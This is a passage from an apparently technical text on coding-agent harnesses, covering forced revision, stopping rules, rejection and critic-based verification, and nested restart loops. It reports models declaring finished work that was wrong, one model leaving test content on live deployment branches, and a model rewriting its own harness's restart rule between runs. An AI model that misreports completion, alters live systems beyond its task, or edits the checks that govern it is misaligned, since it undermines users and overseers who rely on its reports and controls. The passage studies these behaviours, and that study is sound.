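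### When the harness won't accept the result

Gao and colleagues also used a harness to force the 7-billion-parameter model to revise each of 30 programs three times, even if it had already succeeded. When the model received current test details, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By the end, 85.3% had been correct at some point. When the model was told only pass or fail, the share stayed between 70% and 72%, so forced revision does not always make the results worse.

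Whether another revision helps depends on how many programs are already correct. If q is that share, α the chance of repairing a wrong program and β the chance of breaking a correct one, the expected change is

(1 − q)α − qβ

This is negative when q is greater than α / (α + β). Based on the counts in the earlier table, the threshold for the larger model with neutral text is 119 / (119 + 17), or 87.5%. With current test results, it rises to about 97%.

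A harness can avoid much of this damage by stopping at the right time. Gao and colleagues applied different stopping rules to 900 recorded sequences of revisions. When the rule required only the model's statement that it had finished, the harness accepted a program in almost every sequence, but 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests available during the run, that figure fell to 2.4%, and the share of sequences that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%. Both rules were applied to the same model outputs, so the improvement came entirely from the harness.

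Other experiments let the model respond to the harness's decision. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. They compared each model's results in a basic harness with its results under 17 methods of checking its work.

In three of these designs, the harness rejected the model's attempt to finish and told it to keep working. Depending on the design, average success rose by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench, at about 1.5 to 1.8 times the cost. On Terminal-Bench, the models typically took another 12 to 19 steps after a rejection that appeared to come from the user, compared with four to six after a message asking them to inspect their changes.

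The persistence here came from the harness, because the model had already tried to stop. Models used the extra steps in different ways. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had written a pattern for finding dates in a log. After the rejection, it found that the pattern missed dates that came before the IP address, and it corrected the pattern. In another design, Kimi-K2.7-Code received a message to recheck its work on a web deployment. It tested the deployment by adding trial content to the live branches and left the content there, so it failed a task it had passed in the basic harness.

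Zhang and colleagues got better value from a separate critic model that examined the work and reported faults. The critic could run its own checks but not edit anything. Success rates rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench, for at most 1.25 times the cost. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed all of Qwen's own tests. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record had no room for. Qwen then reproduced the fault and fixed it.

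Specific information about a fault therefore seems to help more than an instruction to keep going. However, each average comes from only about 600 runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The designs also share nearly all their baseline runs, so a baseline that was low by chance would make all of them look better.

### A loop around the loop

A harness that restarts a whole run adds a second loop around the ordinary one. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts at a task, each with its own tool calls and observations, and have a reviewer model choose the best. The attempts can use different models.

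A simpler version shows how the two loops differ. In it, the harness runs the tests after each attempt to fix the search program. If any test fails, the harness restores the original files, clears the context and starts again.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A tool call | Starting an attempt |
| Environment | The files and tools | The files, the tools and the model |
| Observation | The output of a command | Whether the tests passed at the end |
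| Next decision | Which tool call to write, or whether to finish | Whether to start again |

In the inner loop, the restart code is part of the model's environment, because no tool call can change it. In the outer loop, the restart code is the agent and the model is part of its environment, since the code runs the model repeatedly until a run succeeds.

If code restarts the model with a fresh context after each failure, the context for the fifth attempt contains no sign of the previous four. The model may pursue the goal intelligently within each attempt, but the persistence across attempts comes from the restart code, because the model has no record of having failed.

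The restart code is a very limited agent, if it is one at all. It always responds to the test result, but only by stopping or starting again. Guo and colleagues exclude fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change, and the restart code barely avoids this exclusion. Agentless lacks even this limited outer loop, because the number of patches it generates doesn't depend on how good the earlier ones are.

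The division between the loops is less clear when the harness carries information from one attempt to the next. If it adds a note such as "the last attempt did not handle queries made only of spaces", the model can adjust its approach, so learning from failure depends on both loops. Fu and colleagues describe a similar harness-level cycle of planning, execution and verification.

Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 coding agents combine more than one kind of loop. The loop criterion depends on what closes the loop, but these systems contain several loops, and different parts close them.

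A third loop, like the one in SIA, can also change the harness between runs. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a capable model can write these edits for its own harness, but a small model usually needs a stronger model to write them. A model may therefore rewrite between runs the restart rule that it could not change during a run.
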